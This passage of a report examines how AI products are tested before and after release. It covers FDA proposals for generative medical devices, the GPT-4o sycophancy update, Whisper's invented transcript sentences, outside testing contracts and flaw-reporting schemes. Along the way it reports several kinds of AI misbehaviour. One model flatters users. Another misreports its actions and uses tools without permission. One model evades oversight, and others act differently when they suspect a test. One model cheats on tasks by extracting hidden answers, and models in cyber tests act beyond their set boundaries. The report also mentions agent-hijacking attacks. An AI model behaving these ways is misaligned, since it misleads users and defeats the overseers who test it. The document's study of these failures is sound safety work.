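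The paper's main idea about monitoring is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists three methods under consideration: repeating a standard set of tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for a decline in performance. Current quality rules require a manufacturer to verify a product again after a design change, but a generative product can get worse without one. Many generative products will also depend on another company's foundation model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asked how a manufacturer could detect and respond to updates to that model.

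A reasonable argument for the exchange is that a generative device can receive so many inputs, and give so many answers, that nobody can test them all. The FDA has already tried something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

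For bias, though, the exchange looks bad, because monitoring is slow to detect a steady gap in missed cases, while a test on archived images can find it before anyone is harmed. The FDA could accept uncertainty about unforeseeable inputs and still require results by race for foreseeable ones.

It may be years before any of this becomes a requirement. The FDA's page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is not guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may require new powers. She adds that the FDA has long formally allowed data collected after a device goes on sale to make up for gaps in earlier evidence, but has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

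The FDA had received more than 500 submissions by the time the comment period closed in October, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that health care providers again wanted developers held responsible, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products. Developers do know their products best, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result, and they would depend on hospitals for the diagnoses.

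In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to how the FDA would classify risk. The FDA's framework sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber feared that small differences in classification could lead to large differences in requirements, and that companies would design products to stay just inside a category. It preferred requirements that rise gradually with risk, including controls after sale. It also opposed the FDA's plan to assess a device's general "competency", somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, and asked for tests of the specific tasks a device performs. The Chamber's approach may be more useful for detecting bias, because error rates for a defined task can be compared between groups, while a general competency score would average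 across them.

### The contract with ECRI

ECRI, a nonprofit that works on medical device safety, has a contract from the FDA to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract at a conference on November 18, 2026, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI wants to measure how devices perform over time and is looking for American hospitals to take part. Schabacker did not say what the contract was worth, when the work would finish or which hospitals had joined.

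ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports. If the network collects only incidents, it will have the same difficulty with bias as MAUDE. The new framework could avoid this difficulty by counting every patient, provided that the hospitals record race and share outcomes as well as complaints.

Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide, before installing a product, who has the authority to switch it off. He doubted that a clinician's brief glance at an X-ray is much of a safeguard unless the hospital checks how often it catches serious errors. A hospital that discovers a gap in accuracy between patient groups will face a harder decision than one whose software has crashed, because the product will still work well for most of its patients.

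## Case reports from chatbots that passed in-house testing

The FDA's incident database covers medical devices, not general-purpose chatbots. Much of the public evidence about flaws in chatbots comes from case reports, in which the developer or outside researchers describe a single failure in detail. Unlike a count of incidents, a good case report can explain which tests the developer ran and why they missed the flaw.

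### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later. That post is the main evidence about what happened inside the company. OpenAI had an interest in presenting itself well, but the post includes admissions that reflect badly on it.

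In the last stage of training, a model writes responses to prompts, OpenAI rates them with several reward signals, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. This update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback from users, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

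Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Invented figures show how that can happen. A user presents a bad business plan, and the model can answer honestly or with flattery. The honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

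| Weight given to user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Suppose two changes each shift 20 percentage points of weight towards approval. The honest answer still scores higher with either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher with both, so training makes flattery more common. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal this problem.

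In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that high scores from it were too easy to get. The article also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. ChatGPT's users do both when they rate its answers to their prompts.

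OpenAI tested the combined update in four ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talked with the model and judged its behaviour | Some felt that it was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
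| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no result that stood in the way of release |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Users seemed to like the update |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI could have foreseen the problem, because its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of release testing. The safety evaluations were unlikely to catch the problem because they mostly covered users with bad intentions, and a sycophantic model can also harm users without them.

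A larger A/B test would not have helped either. The rule of three works only if graders recognise failures, and here the graders were users who often enjoyed the flattery. If 55% of users prefer a flattering model, testing it on ten times as many people only makes the developer more confident in the mistaken conclusion that it is better.

The update had good scores, but some testers had a vague sense that something was wrong. OpenAI released it anyway and later said this was the wrong call. In a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting its automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. Lambert is more sympathetic, pointing out that models often seem odd and that researchers are used to trusting what they can measure.

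OpenAI could have spent a day finding out what bothered the testers, for instance by giving the model bad plans and checking whether it praised them more when users said the plans were their own. It could have done this without cancelling the update. A policy of cancelling every release that made a tester uneasy might keep a company from releasing anything.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

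Nobody tested the model for sycophancy before its release. Testers did notice a symptom of it, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Lambert blames errors in training and evaluation. He rejects the view, which he says some respected people in AI hold, that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose and withdrew it only because of the backlash. The published account fits his explanation better, but it doesn't rule out that commercial pressure influenced how much weight OpenAI gave to users' approval.

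### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a release, even when other measurements looked good. It also promised to give more weight to spot checks, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It said it would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

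Some evidence suggests that OpenAI followed through. By September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had an alignment evaluation that could block even its own staff from using a model. Later that month it cancelled the release of another model partly because of deception, one of the problems it had promised to treat as a reason to block. However, these changes in procedure don't show whether ChatGPT now flatters people less. Measuring that would require running the same sycophancy test on models from before and after the changes.

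### Invented sentences in transcripts

Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, also passed its developer's tests despite a serious flaw, though it is not a chatbot. OpenAI released it in September 2022 with results showing that it transcribed speech more accurately than competing products. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Careless Whisper* that it sometimes added whole sentences nobody had said.

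The team used 13,140 recordings, averaging ten seconds each, from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group who do not. Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain injury, often a stroke. In April and May 2023, the team ran each recording through Whisper twice. Invented text usually differed between runs, so the researchers looked for transcripts that disagreed and were longer than what the speaker had said, then checked them by hand. In one recording, the speaker mentioned only bread and peanut butter, but the first transcript added a mixing bowl of softened butter and the second added an egg wash.

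Whisper invented text for 187 of the recordings (1.4%) in at least one of the two runs, and for about 1.2% in any single run. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed invented text that was the same in both runs. About 38% of the affected transcripts contained something potentially harmful. Some contained descriptions of violence, and others included false names, relationships or illnesses. Some included a message thanking the audience for watching, or a website address.

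A ten-minute conversation contains 60 ten-second stretches. If the rate of 1.2% per recording applied independently to each stretch, the transcript would have about a 50% chance of containing invented text.

OpenAI's accuracy results could be correct and still hide invented sentences. The standard measure, word error rate, divides the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number of words spoken. Suppose 1,000 recordings contain 15 words each, and Whisper adds a 15-word sentence to 12 of them. The word error rate rises by only 1.2 percentage points, the same as if Whisper had misheard 180 words. But a reader can usually guess that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", while an invented sentence about a patient's illness may look normal.

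Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for the control group (p = 0.019). Koenecke and colleagues suggest that long pauses are part of the reason, because Whisper may generate text from background noise. On average, 41% of a recording by someone with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. In the team's statistical model, that difference raises the odds of invented text by about 28%. Pauses may not explain the whole gap. After adjusting for pauses and other factors, the odds were still about 44% higher for people with aphasia, though this estimate narrowly missed statistical significance.

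In December 2023 the team ran Whisper on the 187 recordings again, and it invented text for only 12 of them. The drop wasn't due to luck, because Whisper had invented text for 125 of the 187 in both earlier runs. The researchers attribute the drop to an update OpenAI made in late November.

The researchers also tested products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies on the same 187 recordings, found no comparable problem, and concluded that the flaw was specific to OpenAI. That conclusion is too strong because the team had chosen those recordings for Whisper's failures on them. Another product could have invented sentences elsewhere in the archive, and this test would have missed them.

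Hospitals have used such software. Koenecke (2025), in a summary also titled *Careless Whisper*, cites an Associated Press report that a transcription tool used in hospitals "invents things no one ever said". Healthcare Brew (2024) warns that these errors could lead to inaccurate assessments in patients' records. But the 1.4% rate comes from research interviews, and the rate in doctors' consultations could differ.

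*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes Whisper as still widely used and still prone to writing a sentence when nobody is speaking. Developers have trained other systems, such as Distil-Whisper, on its transcripts, and this could pass the flaw on to them.

Recent studies measure the problem by giving Whisper recordings with no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a rate of 86.9% for the same version on their own test set. The difference suggests the rate depends heavily on which sounds the testers choose. Neither figure is comparable with the 1.4% from the interviews,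 where people were talking most of the time. Aparin and colleagues reduced the 86.9% rate to 27.3% by altering Whisper's internal activity, which slightly lowered its accuracy on real speech.

OpenAI could have run a test like this before release. The correct transcript of a silent recording is blank, so nobody needs to transcribe it. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) mentions that Whisper has built-in rules for avoiding some failures, so its developers knew that it could go wrong, but they may not have known how often it invented sentences. Most likely, they measured average accuracy and did not count invented sentences separately.

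### Users in a mental health crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of severe distress or unhealthy attachment. The table combines the percentages from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) with the 800 million weekly users reported in Zeff's *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025).

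| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users belong to more than one row, and the share of messages about suicide also includes less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

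The figures are uncertain because the conditions are rare. Suppose 0.03% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's software detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users, and two thirds of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and says its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

These figures also don't measure how often ChatGPT gave an inadequate response, such as agreeing with a delusion. Many people in a crisis would have been in one without ChatGPT, and it may have responded well to them. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 had reduced inadequate responses in real use by 65% for psychosis, mania and similar problems, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. It did not give the rates before or after the update. A 65% reduction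 could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many people received an inadequate response.

OpenAI also published scores on collections of difficult conversations.

| Test | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI built the mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the earlier model was bound to score low. The scores therefore exaggerate both the original problem and the improvement. Clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses, depending on the topic. The choice of cases distorts their judgements less, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

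OpenAI already tested new models for their responses to suicide and self-harm, but it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests only in October 2025, after it had released GPT-5. The company had said at GPT-5's launch that it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so it knew then that its tests were incomplete.

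Changes in use also contributed. OpenAI wrote in its account of the GPT-4o update that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. A test built on older conversations would have contained few of these requests. But OpenAI later had clinicians write good answers to difficult prompts and rate the model's responses, which it could have done before the launch.

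### A model that failed its tests

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But in internal tests, it was less reliable than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before acting. It sometimes used outside tools and services without permission, even when that might be unsafe.

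Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other ways, such as "model laziness", according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. As with the GPT-4o update, the company had to weigh better performance against worse behaviour, but this time it held the model back. In 2025 the only warning was a feeling among some testers. The main difference in 2026 seems to be that OpenAI had measured the bad behaviour, by comparing the new model's honesty and willingness to stay within its instructions with the previous model's.

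The case shows that in-house testing can stop a flawed model, but it does not show how many other flaws the same tests miss. OpenAI also does not withhold every model with a known problem. According to the Milwaukee Sun, the company had warned that GPT-6 Astra, which it released, could at times evade human oversight.

Tests are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

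### Why case reports cannot give a miss rate

The miss rate of a company's testing is the number of flaws it misses divided by the total number of flaws. Case reports mostly cover the missed flaws, and the invented figures below show why that isn't enough to work out the rate.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws before testing | 100 | 10 |
| Caught before release | 95 | 5 |
| Missed | 5 | 5 |
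| Miss rate | 5% | 50% |

If every missed flaw becomes public, both companies have five embarrassing cases each, although Company A's tests are far better. Outsiders rarely learn how many flaws were caught before release, because a company that finds a problem in training can fix it without telling anyone. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed even the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra only after the Wall Street Journal's story about it.

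The Journal called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. That may be true of whole releases, but it gives little indication of how often developers catch a flaw, retrain the model and release it a few weeks later.

The row for missed flaws is also incomplete. OpenAI noticed the GPT-4o problem within days because the change was sudden and obvious to many users. Whisper's invented sentences are harder to notice because someone has to compare the transcript with the recording. The Koenecke team began its tests seven months after the release. If a chatbot gave slightly worse medical advice to one ethnic group, the flaw could go unnoticed for much longer, because each user sees only their own conversations. Famous cases therefore tend to involve flaws that are easy to see, which makes discovery after release look faster than it usually is.

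Differences in how much developers disclose also distort the picture. OpenAI supplied much of the evidence about the GPT-4o update and all of the figures on users in crisis. A competitor that published nothing about similar failures would appear to have fewer of them. To calculate a miss rate, a developer would have to record every flaw it found at any stage and keep looking just as hard after release. Even then, the rate would be a minimum, because some flaws would remain undiscovered.

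## What contracted and independent testers can find

Outside testers sometimes find flaws that a developer's staff missed, but they need access to the system. Contracted testers usually get it before release, while most independent testers have to wait until the product is available.

### The terms of contracted testing

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared how eight developers had arranged outside testing. It relied mostly on the companies' publications and survey answers.

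| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Not given | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine organisations | Two to three weeks | Testers, after company approval, or freely if they tested the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Not given; DeepMind's staff wrote the reports |
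| xAI, Grok-4 | Unnamed | More than five weeks | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | An institute under a Chinese ministry | Not given | Testers, without approval, after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned | – | – |

Developers choose most of these testers and often pay them. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that the payment never depends on the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do without human help, says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts free use of the models but no payment. Even unpaid testers have a reason to avoid conflict with a developer if they hope to be invited back.

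The testers look for a narrow range of dangers. For GPT-5, they mainly examined help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, the ability to act autonomously, deception, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Microsoft's team also covered psychosocial harms. None of the testing scopes in the comparison mentions unequal performance between groups of people, although the "societal risk" that DeepMind's testers examined might include it. Even excellent testing within these scopes could miss a chatbot that gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group.

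They also work fast. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, four weeks before the release, and spent three weeks on the evaluation. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists two weeks for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and eight days for the biosecurity group SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5. The tasks differed, so these figures don't prove that developers are allowing less time.

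Outsiders may test a different version from the one users get. OpenAI gave GPT-5's testers both early versions and the final candidates, but the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later training can introduce flaws absent from a snapshot, and so can updates after launch. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried GPT-4o before its launch, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They could not have found the sycophancy that an update introduced in April 2025.

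### Who controls the findings

OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with testers. Testers must submit their work for written approval before publishing it, and anything they discover with an unreleased model, including a snapshot, is confidential. A flaw that a tester saw only in an early snapshot can therefore stay secret after the product launches.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol if the conclusion depended on non-public information. OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the review. METR still told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

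Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators could reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Another person said the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

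METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where they depended on redacted material, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's account of that evidence.

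### Flaws that contracted testers found

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the company released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access. The institute received prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed. It could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI switched off the system that would have banned the institute's accounts.

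UK AISI attacked the prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its monitoring software. OpenAI does not say how many of the flaws it fixed, but UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

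The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but found two security flaws only when it tested the released product. At first the team thought attackers could not use them. It then combined them with a trick for hijacking the AI agent, and this attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Early access helped the team understand the system, but finding the flaws took more time and expertise in both AI and conventional security.

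Outsiders have also caught misbehaviour that a developer's own assessment missed. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted some minor cases absent from the company's alignment assessment and suspected there were others. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found this partly reassuring, because people can catch misbehaviour that is easy to see. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to hide it.

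These successes mostly involved security holes and misconduct by a model, which a tester can often demonstrate with one clear example. None required comparing error rates between groups of people.

### Which limits a better contract would remove

A developer could widen the scope of testing, allow more time or give up its right to block publication. Some developers are moving towards deeper access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators inside a company can watch a model during training and ask staff about odd results. This would help in a case like GPT-4o's, where some testers had felt that something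 was slightly off.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for such evaluations. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators may see or how they should report it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator.

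Other limits apply to all pre-release testers, whatever their contract. Ten testers who each hold 200 conversations a day for three working weeks produce 30,000 conversations. If none goes wrong, a product with 500 million weekly conversations could still have up to 50,000 failures a week, by the rule of three. Six weeks of testing would only halve that figure.

Results also depend on how much computing power testers use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites cyberattack tests in which UK AISI let models generate 100 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 10 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. Such a score is a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because a determined attacker could use more computing power.

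METR's main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was even less certain. It estimates the length of tasks, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by suggesting that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave with real users.

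More realistic tests can be more dangerous. In July 2026, models in cybersecurity tests run by UK AISI and the company Irregular acted on systems outside the intended boundaries. OpenAI (2026) responded that it would review how it agrees the scope of such tests and when it allows testers internet access or weaker safeguards. Stricter rules could prevent accidents but could also make the tests less realistic.

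### What independent testers add

Independent testers can choose questions that no developer thought to pay for. One team used recordings of people with aphasia to test Whisper and found invented sentences in its transcripts. Another audited chest X-ray models and separated the errors by race. Neither team needed the developer's agreement about what to look for. Users around the world also have a wider range of languages, jobs and habits than a hundred hired testers can cover.

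Contracted and independent testers can study some systems much more easily than others. METR lists 15 evaluation reports on AI models, of which 12 came from partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, which anyone can download. Anyone with an account can use a commercial chatbot, but the company can close the account.

A policy brief from Stanford HAI reports that AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend the accounts of researchers who report flaws. It examined seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. Many companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but more than a year later they had kept that promise unevenly, according to Stanford HAI. Researchers who risk losing their accounts partway through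 a study may choose a less risky subject.

Testing medical software, such as a mammography product, requires a licence rather than just an account, as well as images from patients whose diagnoses and race are on record. The teams at Duke and Johns Hopkins had the patients' records because they worked at hospitals. Legal protection would not give an outsider the software or the images.

Outsiders with less access to patients can still study how people really use chatbots if the developer shares data. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page offers researchers a dataset on how people use Claude. That could help them choose realistic test questions, though the company decides what the dataset contains.

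### The proposal for a shared reporting system

Someone who finds a flaw also needs to tell the people who can fix it. At present, the finder tends either to email the developer, and perhaps never hear of the matter again, or to post it on social media. The proposal that Stanford HAI described in April 2025 borrows from software security, where companies have long invited outsiders to look for weaknesses. It has three parts:

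1. Testers would fill in a standard report with enough detail for others to reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency. They would also follow good-faith rules, such as doing no harm to users and protecting privacy.
2. Companies would give legal and technical protection, known as a safe harbour, to testers who kept to those rules. The companies would not sue them or ban their accounts.
3. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every affected developer and track what the developers did about it.

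The centre is the most ambitious part of the proposal. Ruth Appel, one of the lead researchers, says AI flaws are often "transferable", meaning that systems with similar training data or designs can share them. A flaw reported to one company may therefore affect several others. Without a centre, the person who finds it has to work out which companies to contact and contact each one.

### What has happened since

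Several of the same researchers have built a working version of the reporting system. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 12 existing channels run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Three accepted anonymous reports, eight coordinated with other organisations, and nine allowed public disclosure. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields.

The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some security researchers tried the FLARE-AI form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. People who submit reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted details such as the exact version of a model and whether the user reached it through an app or another company's product. The form has six required fields and shows further questions only where they apply, up to about 30 in total.

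Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that sending one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more. Their reporting system, FLARE-AI, is meant to do it with a single submission, but the version released in July 2026 was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. The announcement gives no figures for reports received or flaws fixed, so there is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed sooner.

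Legal protection for researchers has also advanced. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* reports that it builds on a safe harbour for ordinary software, which HackerOne introduced in 2022 and many organisations adopted. A safe harbour like this protects researchers only if the company whose product they are testing has adopted it.

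Such reward programmes, called bug bounties, now cover some AI flaws that are not security holes. OpenAI (2026) opened one in March for safety problems and misuse. For example, OpenAI accepts attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, provided they work at least half the time. It excludes ordinary jailbreaks, although it sometimes runs private programmes for them. It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

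A racial gap in accuracy fits those terms badly, because the harm is spread over many people and fixing it may mean collecting new data and retraining the model. Whisper's invented sentences appeared in about 1.2% of recordings per run, so they would also fall far below the 50% standard if OpenAI applied it to all flaws.

### Objections to open reporting

An easier form would probably bring in more poor reports. If people submitted 1,000 reports a month, each went to 12 organisations, and a first check took 15 minutes, the organisations would spend 3,000 hours a month on first checks. If the centre checked each report once and forwarded only the good ones, first checks would take 250 hours. This is a good argument for a centre with its own staff, which would need funding, but a weaker one for software that only forwards forms.

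Privacy is a problem when the evidence is somebody's conversation or medical scan. The proposal's good-faith rules help, but anyone verifying a racial gap needs the patients' race and diagnoses. A report can give the number of sick patients and missed cases in each group instead of individual records, and the developer can then repeat the test on its own data.

A tester who gets an image generator to produce sexual images of a child may commit a crime by saving the output as evidence, whatever the motive. Only one of the 12 channels in the survey by Longpre and colleagues had guidance on this. FLARE-AI addresses the issue at the first step and directs people to the authorities instead of accepting the material.

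Publishing a flaw can also help attackers, especially if the same attack works on several companies' models. In software security, people who find a flaw usually give the developer time to fix it before publishing. This practice suits jailbreaks better than bias. An attacker gains little from knowing that a product misses more cancers in Black women, but hospitals need to know at once, so a long delay would mostly harm patients.

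### Whether flaw reports would reveal bias

No single example proves a difference in error rates. This is the biggest doubt about using this system for bias, and it also applies to the FDA's incident reports. Suppose a chatbot advises patients on how soon to see a doctor, and a tester submits pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's race. The Black patient gets less urgent advice than the white patient in 8% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 3%. A second chatbot is merely inconsistent. It gives the Black patient less urgent advice in 5.5% of pairs and the white patient less urgent advice in another 5.5%.

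A tester who tried 100 pairs on the second chatbot would probably find five or six in which the Black patient got less urgent advice. Any one of these would look like convincing evidence of racial bias, so a useful report would have to include all the pairs, not just the striking ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the real bias in the first chatbot, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester would need about 340 pairs. Running that many is easy on a public chatbot unless the company suspends the account for asking 680 similar questions, so legal protection would help.

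The system would help less with medical imaging. FLARE-AI covers general-purpose AI, so most radiology products fall outside it. The known findings on chest X-rays, mammograms and the care management algorithm came from researchers who compared thousands of patients and published in journals. There is little evidence that a system of individual reports would have found them.

Once researchers have found a bias in one product, a coordination centre that covered medical software could still help by making sure other manufacturers heard about it. For example, the Johns Hopkins team showed that one mammography product gave more false alarms for women with biopsy clips. Other manufacturers could check their own products on archived images of such women.
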